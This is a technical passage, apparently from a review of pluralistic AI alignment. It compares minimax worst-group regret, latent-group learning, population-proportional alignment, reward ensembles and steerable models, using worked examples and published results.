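Clustering people by their choices also groups together those who share an error. In the earlier vaccine example, minimax regret gave the false answer 4/7 of the time because the 5% who preferred it counted as a separate group. If the developer used demographic groups instead, and the 5% were spread evenly across them, every group would prefer the true answer on average, so minimax regret would always give it. Averaging over broad groups can therefore keep a minority's prejudices, as well as its needs, from affecting the result.

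Latent groups avoid the stereotypes attached to race or age, but an algorithm can still misjudge someone from a handful of choices. It can also assign people with unusual tastes to a cluster that doesn't fit them. Because people don't know which cluster they belong to, they can't complain on its behalf.

A third possibility is to let people choose their own groups. Someone who is a Catholic, a nurse and a wheelchair user could then say which of these matters for a given question. The developer needs to know only what people volunteer, and nobody gets a label they reject. But this favours people who are organised and have time to take part, and a group's most vocal members may not be typical of it. Because minimax regret does not weight groups by size, a dozen people who registered as a group would have as much influence as a group of a million. A minimum size would prevent that, but it would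 also exclude genuine small minorities.

### When do choices reveal latent groups?

If each person makes only one choice between two answers, even unlimited data isn't enough to distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for the case where each person's reward is a sum of an answer's known features, such as relevance and style, multiplied by that person's own weights.

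Suppose that half the population has weights β and the other half has the exact opposite, −β. Let d be the difference in reward between two answers for someone with weights β. For everyone else the difference is −d, so under the Bradley–Terry model the first answer wins with probability

½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½σ(d) + ½(1 − σ(d)) = ½

Every comparison comes out 50–50 whatever β is. If β is zero, everyone is indifferent, and the data look the same.

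A divided population and an indifferent one need very different treatment. Suppose half of people value a blunt, a middling and a cautious answer at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half value them at −3, 0 and 3. Under any model, at least one of the two halves has a regret of 3 or more. In a population that values all three answers equally, every model has zero regret.

Asking each person to pick the best of three answers separates these cases. In the divided population, only 5% pick the middling answer, because almost everyone has a favourite at one end. In the indifferent population, a third pick it. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues, which says that one choice among at least three answers per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights from unlimited people, if:

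- rewards are linear in known features and choices follow the multi-answer version of the Bradley–Terry formula;
- the answers' features vary independently in every direction around zero;
- the prompts and answers that people see don't depend on their preferences;
- extreme weights are rare enough, as they are in a bell curve.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that rewards depend on known features. It assumes instead that people's rewards for a set of answers follow a joint normal distribution. Under that assumption, asking people to pick the best of three answers can reveal which answers the same people tend to like, but asking them to choose between two can't.

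Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that two comparisons per person also suffice. If each person compares the blunt and middling answers on two similar prompts, 91% of the divided population above choose the same way both times, compared with 50% of the indifferent one. Ge and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the developer can produce a pair of answers that differ in any chosen direction. The number of people needed grows as a power of the number of features, which could be very large for a language model.

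Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that no fixed number of two-way comparisons per person would be enough. Their proof covers only one comparison per person, and Ge and colleagues show that two are enough under their own assumptions. Learning one particular person's weights takes many more, at least as many as there are features. But minimax regret requires only the groups' preferences, not a list of who belongs to which group.

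Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per person is enough to determine the average person's weights, and therefore which answer has the highest average reward. Their proof scales everyone's weights to the same length, which assumes that nobody cares more overall than anyone else. The earlier examples don't make that assumption, which is why comparisons could hide how strongly a minority cared.

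Recovering groups in practice is harder than the theorems suggest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. They used their clustering algorithm, EM-DPO, to train a set of models, then tested how often the best model for each type predicted that type's choices:

| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
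|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Clusters from two-way choices | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Clusters from three-way choices | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| True types known, with more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices helped the two opposed types but closed only about a quarter of the gap between pooling and knowing the true types. The third type did slightly worse than under pooling.

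Asking the same person a question more than once is another way to detect a lasting split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) defines persistent disagreement as the variance in average answer across people, with the two answers scored as +1 and −1. It shows that this variance equals twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person contradicts themselves. If two people disagree half the time and a person contradicts themselves 10% of the time, persistent disagreement is 0.8 out of a possible 1. If a person instead contradicts themselves half the time, it is zero.

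This assumes that people make the second choice afresh. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, the split will look more lasting than it is. Repeating a question also can't show whether someone who keeps changing their mind is careless or has no preference, so Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting people abstain too. A developer could repeat questions and allow abstentions for a small sample of people, and collect ordinary comparisons from everyone else.

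### How small can a group be?

The largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten groups all have a true regret of 1 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the largest estimate will average about 1.15. A developer would report that some group is doing worse than the rest when none is.

Small groups make this worse. Suppose that ten groups have the same true regret, that individual losses have a standard deviation of 1, and that the developer samples 1,000 people from each of nine groups but only 10 from the last. The small group will have the highest estimated regret about 44% of the time, and training would repeatedly adjust the model to suit the quirks of those ten people. The small group will also have the lowest estimate about 44% of the time, so noise can just as easily hide a real problem.

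*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice of cluster size as a trade-off between bias and variance. Large clusters mix people who want different things, and small ones have too little data. Learning features of answers that everybody's preferences share helps, as it did for SharedRep-RLHF. But the paper's error bound is more believable than the SharedRep-RLHF bound because it includes a term that shrinks only as each person supplies more comparisons, however many other people take part.

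A partial remedy is to find the worst-served group with half of the data and measure its regret with the other half, which removes the bias caused by picking the highest figure. If the result is still very uncertain, collecting more data from that group is better than changing the model for everyone. Ignoring groups below a certain size is easier, but it leaves the smallest minorities without protection.

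### What can a group gain by misreporting?

Under minimax regret, a group gains by exaggerating what it would lose. Suppose that A prefers x to y 70% of the time and B prefers y to x 70% of the time. If both report honestly, the model gives each answer half the time. If A's members agree to choose x 99% of the time, their apparent stake rises from 0.85 to 4.6, and the model gives x 84% of the time. B could do the same to restore the even split, but everyone would then appear to care intensely.

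A group can also exaggerate its ideal. In the worked example, suppose that A claims to value x at 25 instead of 20. Minimax regret then gives x 75% of the time and z 25%, instead of 20% x and 80% y. A's true average reward rises from 17.6 to 18.25, and B's falls from 3.6 to 3. (A could get a similar result by claiming to love an answer it never expects to see.)

Latent groups are especially vulnerable to manipulation, because a few people who coordinate their choices can form a cluster. Suppose that 1% of annotators choose x 99% of the time, while the rest choose y 90% of the time. If the algorithm identifies them as separate groups, minimax regret gives x 68% of the time. Under averaging, the 1% would have almost no effect.

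Park and colleagues point to online ratings, where people give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view. They propose that annotators report a probability for each answer and face a cost that makes honesty their best strategy. Their mechanism is designed for rules that maximise total welfare, so honesty may not be the best strategy under minimax regret. The developer must also be able to impose the cost, which is easier with paid annotators than with volunteers.

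### Can a developer do without group labels?

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, which aims to make a model give each answer about as often as people rank it first, so an answer that 30% of people like best should appear about 30% of the time. The method doesn't need annotator IDs.

Pairwise data don't always show how many people rank an answer first. If half of people rank three answers a > b > c and the other half rank them c > b > a, every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if half rank them b > a > c and the other half c > a > b. But nobody ranks b first in the first population, while half of people do in the second.

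The data do put an upper limit on the share of people who rank an answer first. Those people choose it over every rival, so their share can't exceed the answer's lowest win rate against any rival. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit for each answer and set the answer's probability in proportion to it.

In the earlier colour example, where two people like red best and three like blue best, the lowest win rates are 40% for red, 60% for blue and 0% for green, which match the shares of first choices. In the a, b, c example, all three lowest win rates are 50%, so the method gives each answer a third of the time. The two answers that people actually like best each get two-thirds of their proper share. With three answers, no method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee more than two-thirds.

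The method also limits manipulation. No matter how a group misreports its preferences, it can't get its favourite more than (1 + w)/2 of the time, where w is its true share of the population. In the example with the coordinated 1%, x would appear about 11% of the time instead of 68%, almost entirely because other people occasionally choose x.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, a group that misreported could raise its favourite film's probability by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under a version of their method that slightly favours popular answers. They didn't test minimax regret.

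The fully proportional version won less often than RLHF, beating a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons against RLHF's 78%. But it gave every film at least 49% of its proper share on average, while RLHF left at least one film that somebody liked best with no chance.

The benefit was less clear in fine-tuning the language model Qwen2.5-3B. The worst-off group's fraction of its proper share rose from 0.38 under DPO to 0.50 when groups differed in preferred style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they differed in expertise.

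Population-proportional alignment counts only first choices, so it isn't a substitute for minimising regret. In the worked example, with everyone choosing consistently, it picks x 54% of the time and y and z 23% each. A's regret is then 2.3 and B's is 2.6, both close to the minimax figure of 2.4. This is a coincidence, because the method would give the same mixture if B's losses were ten times larger.

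Halpern and colleagues describe another way to avoid clustering people, which some of them proposed in 2025. The developer fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed win rates, so a 60–40 split in the data stays 60–40. The developer could then treat each model as a group when calculating regret. But different sets of models can match the same win rates. In the a, b, c example, one set makes b everybody's second choice, and another makes it the favourite of half the population and the last choice of the other half. The developer could therefore calculate quite different regrets for b from the same data.

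## How is a model trained to minimise worst-group regret?

A developer first trains a separate policy for each group, then trains one shared policy to keep the largest regret small. A group's regret is how far the shared policy falls short of that group's own policy. Chidambaram and colleagues' method for both stages needs no reward model or group labels. In tests with simulated annotators, it reduced worst-group regret by 46% on one dataset and 17% on another, compared with ordinary DPO. There is little evidence so far on how much this lowers average reward, and none on whether real people would be happier with the result.

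### Learning the groups and their policies

The first stage, EM-DPO, combines DPO with expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data that come from several unlabelled sources. The developer chooses a number of groups, K, and starts with K slightly different copies of the model. (Identical copies would explain everyone's choices equally well, so nothing would ever separate them.) Training then repeats two steps:

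1. Calculate the probability that each annotator belongs to each group. For group k, this is proportional to the group's estimated share of the population, multiplied by the probability that policy k gives to each of the annotator's choices.
2. Retrain each policy with DPO on everybody's choices, weighting each annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that group. Each group's new share is the average of these probabilities.

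In the worked example, 70% of people belong to group A and pick x over y 95% of the time. The other 30% belong to group B and pick x 12% of the time. Someone who picks x once therefore has a 95% chance of belonging to A. If the same person then picks y over x on a similar prompt, the chance drops to 50%, and both choices count with half weight towards each group's policy.

MaxMin-RLHF would put this person entirely in one group. Splitting a person's membership between groups is more cautious when people have made only a few choices each, but it can't supply information that the choices lack, as when each person has made only one choice between two options.

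EM-DPO also assumes that the prompts people see are unrelated to their group. A developer can ensure this by assigning prompts at random. The assumption fails in a dataset like PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts.

To choose K, Chidambaram and colleagues tested the policies on extra choices from each of the true groups. They settled on four groups for both datasets, because the policies' preference for the chosen answers grew little or not at all beyond that. Prediction accuracy showed no trend. They could sample from every true group because they had built the groups themselves. A developer with real annotators can't sample this way.

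### Calculating regret from log-probabilities

The DPO formula's prompt-only term is the same for every answer, so it cancels out of regret and leaves

R_k(π) = β × (average log-ratio over answers from π_k* − average log-ratio over answers from π)

In both averages, the log-ratio is log(an answer's probability under π_k* ÷ its probability under the reference model). To estimate regret, the developer generates answers from each policy and calculates these two probabilities for each answer. The first average never changes, so the developer calculates it only once.

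Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives x, y and z equally often. Group A's best policy then gives x 95.2% of the time, y 4.7% and z 0.1%. The natural logarithm of 95.2 ÷ 4.7 is about 3, which is how much more A values x than y.

### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

The second stage, min-max regret aggregation, treats training as a game. One player adjusts the policy to reduce a weighted average of the groups' regrets, and the other adjusts the weights to increase it. An average is highest when all the weight is on the largest regret, so a policy that does well against every choice of weights has a low worst-group regret. Each round of the full version has four steps:

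1. Generate answers from the current policy.
2. Score them with the current policy, the reference model and all K group policies, and estimate each group's regret.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(step size × regret), then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce the weighted regret plus the drift penalty.

The third step uses multiplicative weights, a general method for playing repeated games. It shifts weight gradually because sudden shifts would make training swing back and forth. In the worked example, a model trained only for B would give z, making A the worst-served group. A model then trained only for A would give x, making B the worst-served group again. Lee and colleagues use a similar game, with reward in place of regret, to find the trade-offs between objectives that a model handles worst.

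This procedure has some theoretical support. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that if one player uses gradient descent and the other uses multiplicative weights, their average play approaches a solution. The proof requires each group's loss to be a convex function of the model's parameters. A language model's loss isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the full version.

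It's still possible to work out what the full version is aiming for. For fixed weights w_k, step 4 is ordinary penalised training with a reward of Σ w_k β log(π_k* ÷ reference model). Putting this reward into the DPO formula gives a best policy proportional to

π_1*^w_1 × π_2*^w_2 × … × π_K*^w_K

The reference model cancels because the weights add up to one, assuming that no group's regret is negative. The target is therefore a weighted geometric mean of the group policies, which favours answers that every heavily weighted group finds acceptable. A developer can't calculate this mean directly because there are too many possible answers, so training has to approximate it.

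### Cheaper versions

The full version takes a lot of compute because all K group policies have to score fresh answers at every step. Chidambaram and colleagues describe two versions that take less.

The mixture-only version trains no new policy. The model picks one of the K group policies at random for each answer, and the developer chooses only how often to pick each. In the worked example without a drift penalty, A's policy always gives x and B's always gives z:

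| | A's policy (x) | B's policy (z) |
|---|---|---|
| A's regret | 0 | 7 |
| B's regret | 4 | 0 |

If the model uses A's policy with probability q, A's regret is 7(1 − q) and B's is 4q. The two are equal at q = 7/11, where the model gives x 64% of the time and z 36%, and both groups have a regret of 2.55. No other mixture does better, because raising q increases B's regret and lowering it increases A's. The best policy that can also give y has a worst-group regret of 2.4, but the mixture-only version never gives y because it is neither group's favourite.

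The difference of 0.15 is small only because y isn't a very good compromise. If each group lost just 0.1 points with y, a policy that always gave y would have a worst-group regret of 0.1, while the mixture-only version would still have 2.55. In the earlier example about the date of Malaysia's independence, the mixture-only version could alternate between 1957 and 1963 even though an explanation of both dates would have satisfied nearly everyone.

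The drift penalty helps a little, since each group's policy then gives y occasionally. With β at 1 and a reference model that gives the three answers equally often, the best policies are:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of the two group policies | 61% | 7% | 32% |
| Best policy overall (geometric mean) | 45% | 36% | 19% |

With more than two groups, multiplicative weights can find the best mixture. One player uses it to choose the mixture, and the other uses it to choose the group weights. Simple updates tend to circle around the solution, so Chidambaram and colleagues use an "optimistic" form, which replaces the latest regrets with twice the latest minus the previous ones to anticipate how they will change. After T rounds, the average mixture's worst-group regret exceeds the lowest that any mixture can achieve by at most a multiple of log K × log T ÷ T.

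The lightweight version also trains a new policy. It first generates and scores one answer to each of 3,072 prompts, then repeats rounds of training and evaluation. Those answers become less typical of the policy as training changes it.

| Version | What the developer pays for | What theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Fresh answers at every step, scored by all K group policies | A solution if losses are convex, which they aren't for a language model |
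| Lightweight | One initial pass, then repeated training | Nothing comparable |
| Mixture only | A table of K × K regrets, then simple arithmetic | Close to the best mixture, which may be far from the best policy |

Even the lightweight version is much slower than ordinary DPO. On eight H100 processors, one DPO run with a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15 minutes. Five rounds of EM-DPO with four groups require 20 such runs, or five hours if done one after another. The initial pass took another hour, and the 20 rounds of aggregation took 15 minutes each, for a total of about 11 hours.

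Much of this cost comes from training a separate best model for every group. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang solve a similar game for prediction, at a cost proportional to the number of groups, and leave open whether a cheaper method exists. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, offer a partial answer for squared error. A group's regret is the most that its loss could fall if the developer corrected the model for that group alone. If the model predicts h and the correct label is Y, adding a correction f lowers the squared error by

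(Y − h)² − (Y − h − f)² = 2(Y − h)f − f²

A group's regret is the largest average reduction in loss that any allowed correction can achieve. Hastings and colleagues therefore train a second model to search for that correction. For neural networks, they found an identity that simplifies the search and saves a lot of computation when there are many groups. But the identity doesn't hold for the logistic loss that DPO uses, so the saving doesn't carry over directly to preference data.

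### What happened in the tests?

Chidambaram and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on two sets of simulated annotators. The first set was based on GlobalOpinionQA's polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of the 1,500 training annotators answered 32 questions, and the chance of choosing an option matched its share of the answers in the poll for the annotator's country. For example, a simulated Mexican had an 84% chance of choosing "support" when asked about using the army against drug traffickers. One of the other options, picked at random, became the rejected answer.

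The second set used the three personality types described earlier, two of which are exact opposites. Simulated annotators chose between phrases such as "act wild and crazy" from the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), a personality test for language models.

| Method | Worst-group regret, GlobalOpinionQA | Worst-group regret, MPI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on pooled choices | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the group policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |
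| Min-max regret aggregation | 1.73 | 3.44 |

The equal mixture did worst on both datasets, so learning the groups isn't enough by itself. But the mixture is a weak baseline, because it uses each of the four policies a quarter of the time and isn't trained to find a compromise. A new policy trained to minimise the groups' average regret would be a stronger baseline. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the improvement comes from the minimax rule or just from training a new policy on the learned groups.

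Aggregation ran for 20 rounds with a step size of 0.01, so if one group's regret stayed three points above another's throughout, its weight would end up only e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as large. If regrets of the size in the table went into the updates, the trained model may be closer to minimising the average regret across groups than to minimising the largest.

The regret figures also depend on policies the method itself learned. If EM-DPO failed to learn what a group wanted, that group's policy would stay close to the reference model. Its log-ratios would then be near zero, and almost any model would seem to serve the group well. This could easily have happened on the personality data, where EM-DPO predicted the choices of the two opposite types only slightly better than chance.

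The researchers chose four latent groups for the personality data, so they report four regret figures for only three personalities. At least one figure therefore describes a group that doesn't match any single personality, and that figure could be the largest. Measuring regret with the simulated annotators' true rewards would have avoided both problems, at least for the personalities, whose rewards the researchers had written down.

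Another weakness of the opinion test is that its held-out questions were rewordings of training questions. It therefore shows whether a model learned the polls, but not whether it can apply a group's views to something new. The simulated annotators also had no lasting individual opinions, only their country's percentages, whereas most real disagreement is between individuals in the same group.

### What did the population lose on average?

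Chidambaram and colleagues report each latent group's regret in these tests but not the average reward. A small simulation in the 2024 version of their paper allows an estimate of average reward. The simulation has 200 annotators in three groups and three possible answers, one for each group. A group gets an average reward of 15 from its own answer and essentially nothing from the other two.

Ordinary DPO always gave the largest group's favourite answer. That group was 53.5% of the annotators, so the other 46.5% had a regret of 15 and the population's average regret was about 7. Min-max training gave each answer about a third of the time, which left every group with a regret of about 10. This cut the largest regret by a third but raised the average by more than 40%.

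The researchers call this outcome "the social optimum", but that is true only if worst-group regret is the right standard. The simulation is an extreme case because it contains no compromise that two groups could both accept. Where a good compromise exists, reducing the largest regret should require much less sacrifice.

### When the worst case is a mistaken reward model

Minimax regret can also protect against errors in a reward model. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) consider every set of rewards within a certain distance of the reward model's predictions. They look for the policy whose largest regret across these sets is smallest. In the version they use for training, the errors for each prompt can total at most δ.

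Suppose a reward model predicts A's rewards of 20, 17 and 13 for x, y and z, and δ is 4. If the policy always gives x, its worst-case regret is 1, which occurs if y is really worth 21. If the policy gives x 87.5% of the time and y 12.5%, its worst-case regret falls to 0.875, which occurs if y is really worth 21 or if x is really worth 24. No policy has a lower worst-case regret.

Maximising the lowest possible reward is more pessimistic. The worst error then always lowers the reward of the answer that the policy gives most often, so the best defence in this example is to give x and y equally often. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks every answer correctly, the regret rule gets at least as much true reward as this alternative. (Always giving the top-ranked answer would do better still, but a developer can't know that the ranking is correct.)

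For a language model, the method becomes a bonus added to the predicted reward. It goes mainly to answers that score well but that the policy seldom gives, and it grows as the policy drifts from the reference model. Wang and colleagues added it to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and trained a model with half a billion parameters. A second reward model, which played no part in training, judged the results:

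| Method | Highest gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| Regret bonus | 1.43 |
| GRPO without the bonus | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Maximising the lowest possible reward | 0.79 |

The averages come from five training runs and suggest that minimising regret may help protect against faulty reward models, though no people judged the answers. Each figure is the highest value a method reached during training, and a developer without the second reward model wouldn't know when to stop training.

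The method does nothing to protect minorities, because its goal is the average reward over all users, which gives no extra weight to a group that loses badly. A developer could take the worst case over both groups and reward errors, but a group with little data has more uncertain rewards and so a larger possible regret. That group might then dominate training because the developer knows little about it.

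*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025), which covers the general theory, distinguishes two benchmarks. "Ex-ante" regret compares a decision with the best single decision for a whole population of cases, and "ex-post" regret compares it with the best decision for each case separately. Worst-group regret is ex-ante. If 60% of a group prefer x by one point and 40% prefer y by one point, a policy that always gives x has zero regret for the group, although its ex-post regret would be 0.4.

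### What about real people?

The newest test on real groups uses the coffee ratings and simulated comparisons mentioned earlier. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings from 3,369 people in six overlapping groups: everyone, plus groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Their method gives each group a weight and a distribution over coffees, and a person in several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' distributions. After each comparison, the method adjusts every group the person belongs to, using updates related to multiplicative weights.

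The table shows the average distortion of the worst-served group, along with the share of its attainable reward that this implies:

| Method | Worst-group distortion | Share of attainable reward |
|---|---|---|
| Separate treatment of groups | 1.08 | 93% |
| No training (all four coffees equally often) | 1.12 | 89% |
| The same method with a single group | 1.25 | 80% |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 78% |

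Training one distribution for everybody raised average reward but left the worst-served group with less reward than a random coffee would have given it. This is good evidence that pooling can harm real groups, but it doesn't test minimax regret. The winning method gives different people different coffees, so it has to know which groups each user belongs to, and it aims to do well for every group rather than to minimise the largest regret of a shared policy. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the data.

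*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses PRISM's real ratings of chatbot answers to compare ordinary training on all the raters with training weighted by sortition, the selection of representative panels by lot. The weighting changes how much each person's ratings count, but the paper doesn't test different ways of combining the rewards of groups that disagree.

In the missing experiment, researchers would learn a reward for each group from real annotators, then use the same rewards to train four chatbots, one each by averaging, maximin reward, Nash welfare and minimax regret. New members of each group would compare every chatbot's answers with those of the model trained for their group alone, without knowing which was which. Reporting both the average result and the worst group's result would show who gains and what is lost under each rule.

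Such an experiment would need many participants. If two groups split 60–40 in opposite directions on a question, members of the losing group would prefer their own group's model to a chatbot trained by averaging 60% of the time, and to one trained by minimax regret 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,500 comparisons from the losing group for each chatbot.

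## Would a steerable model do better than one compromise?

A steerable model can give different people different answers, so it doesn't have to compromise between them. In the worked example, it could give x to group A and z to group B, and neither group would lose anything. That advantage shrinks when the model predicts a user's preferences wrongly. A steerable model also needs a shared default for users it has no information about and shared limits on what users may change.

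### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to reflect disagreement:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from whatever perspective it has been told to take.
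- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as some reference population would.

Overton pluralism works best when people disagree about content. It does little for group A, who want a short, blunt reply and would get three replies in a row. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, sorting their answers into clusters and polling others on which clusters are reasonable. They warn that a badly chosen range of answers creates false balance, and that stating how much support each view has might help.

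Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose two scores for such answers. Coverage is the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people hold. If people hold four views and the answer gives three of them plus two that nobody holds, coverage is 75% and validity is 60%. Their review of work up to October 2026 found four eligible papers on Overton pluralism, none of which tested it for separate countries or demographic groups, so there is little evidence on whether these answers include minorities' views. Training methods are improving, though. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several perspectives, where an earlier system needed a set of community-specific models and another model to summarise their outputs.

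Distributional pluralism has a different weakness. Like population-proportional alignment, it accounts for the size of each group but not for how much each group loses. If 70% of people (group A) like x best and 30% (group B) like z best, the model gives x 70% of the time and z 30%. A's regret is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 and B's is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the worst-group regret is higher than the minimax figure of 2.4.

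A model can also match the population's overall answers while misrepresenting every group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equal groups, one of which chooses an answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gives that answer half the time overall, matching the population.

### Personalisation and reward ensembles

Personalisation steers the model for each individual. The main difficulty is that one person supplies few comparisons, so Park and colleagues learn shared features of answers from everybody's choices, as in SharedRep-RLHF, but estimate separate weights for each person instead of each group. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and estimate only that person's weights.

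This works if the new user cares about the same features as earlier users. Someone who uses a screen reader may care about a feature that never mattered to the people who supplied the data, and then no choice of weights can describe that person's preferences.

A reward ensemble is an alternative that needs fewer resources. The developer keeps a few reward models and trains a policy for each. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) requires the ensemble to be "pairwise calibrated". Each reward model has a weight, and for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first answer should equal the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer the first answer but models with a total weight of 0.7 do, the squared error is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The developer needs several people's votes on each pair, but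 doesn't need to know who cast which vote.

Training adds one model at a time:

1. Fit a reward model to the vote shares.
2. For each pair, subtract the share that the ensemble predicts from the share that people gave.
3. Train another reward model on these differences.
4. Choose new weights for all the models to fit the vote shares as closely as possible, then return to step 2. Stop when the fit on held-out data no longer improves.

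A small ensemble can be enough. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen people, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 0.25 ÷ 25 = 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, in which the number of models needed is inversely proportional to the permitted error.

In tests on four datasets with Llama 3 8B, ensembles of two to four reward models usually had a smaller error than any single reward model that always sides with the majority. That is a low bar, because on a pair where people split 60–40, siding with the majority gives an error of 0.4² = 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% and have no error. The ensemble's real advantage is that each model in it ranks answers consistently from one point of view, so a developer can train a chatbot on that model.

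But a member of the ensemble may not represent anyone's views. The second model learns from the first one's errors, so it gets no consistent guidance on pairs that the first already fits perfectly, including those on which everyone agrees. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove extreme models without adding much error, but this guarantees almost nothing when people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, one of their datasets, the average majority is only 63%, so any reward model disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. The theorem restricts only models that disagree more than twice as often as the best one, or over 74% of the time, so it would not exclude a model that guessed at random and disagreed 50% of the time.

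A developer can use the finished ensemble in any of the three ways Sorensen and colleagues describe: show the policies' answers together, match each user to one policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Matching is the least certain to work because very different ensembles can fit the same votes, so a user's favourite answer might be every policy's second choice.

### How accurate does steering have to be?

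A steerable model can use each group's best policy whenever it talks to a member of that group, which makes every group's regret zero. This argument assumes that the model always recognises the user's group, that it has learned the group's best policy correctly, and that people care only about the answers they get themselves.

Even then, regret is zero only on average within each group. Since most disagreement is between individuals in the same group, steering by group leaves most of it unresolved.

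The first assumption is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose the model is equally likely to identify members of either group correctly. Under "full steering", it always gives users the favourite answer of the group it assigns them to. Under "cautious steering", it chooses answers that minimise worst-group regret, given how often it assigns users to the wrong group.

| Users identified correctly | Worst-group regret, full steering | Worst-group regret, cautious steering |
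|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 65% | 2.45 | 1.91 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

At 65% accuracy, full steering is slightly worse than giving everyone the minimax mixture, because a member of A who gets z loses seven points. Cautious steering does better. At 75% accuracy, it gives x to users who seem to belong to A, while users who seem to belong to B get z 70% of the time and y the other 30%. The y answers reduce the loss for members of A whom the model mistakes for members of B.

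These figures also depend on how good the compromise y is. If both groups lost only 0.1 points from y, full steering would beat it only if the model identified A's members correctly more than 98% of the time. Steering helps most when people want incompatible things and their wishes are easy to recognise.

A model can also ask the user a clarifying question. If the question always revealed the right answer but annoyed every user by half a point, worst-group regret would be 0.5, which is lower than with either kind of steering at 75% or even 90% accuracy.

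### How well do models steer?

The test closest to group steering is *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which used survey answers from 13 overlapping US groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. For each group, the researchers trained four open models with DPO to prefer replies that took the group's most popular position. Every group gained, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened within each of the five categories.

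Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, which roughly doubled the gap. Men started ahead of women, but women gained about three times as much and overtook them. The gaps for education and income are less clear and could be due to the choice of test questions. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences may also be due to chance in training. They add that unequal gains aren't necessarily unfair, because some groups' answers may be further from what the model would have said anyway.

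The absolute level of accuracy matters more for regret. On questions where the groups' most popular answers differed, the untrained models favoured the right group's answer 29% of the time. Training raised this to 41%, while a one-line description of the group in the prompt raised it only to 30%. These percentages can't be used directly in the table above, because a survey question can have more than two options, but steering was still far from reliable. All four models had at most eight billion parameters, and stronger ones may do much better.

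*Beyond the Mean* (2026) found a similar inequality when it used a language model to simulate survey respondents. One measure of agreement with real people was 0.85 for the whole sample and 0.40 for conservatives. The conservative sample was small, so the result is only suggestive.

Other benchmarks test whether a model can recognise the answer that a particular user would prefer. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 288 synthetic users built from World Values Survey responses and style preferences. Given a user's full profile of around 200 value statements, the best models picked the right answer just under 75% of the time. Given only the relevant statements, they scored over 99%. The second score is partly a result of selection, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly when given just the relevant statements. Still, the models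 seem to have had more trouble finding the relevant facts about a user than using them.

Accuracy was one or two points higher for users with secular values than for users with traditional values. When a user's values favoured one answer and their taste in style favoured the other, the models chose the answer that matched the style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. A steerable model could therefore match a religious user's preferred tone while giving advice that the user rejects.

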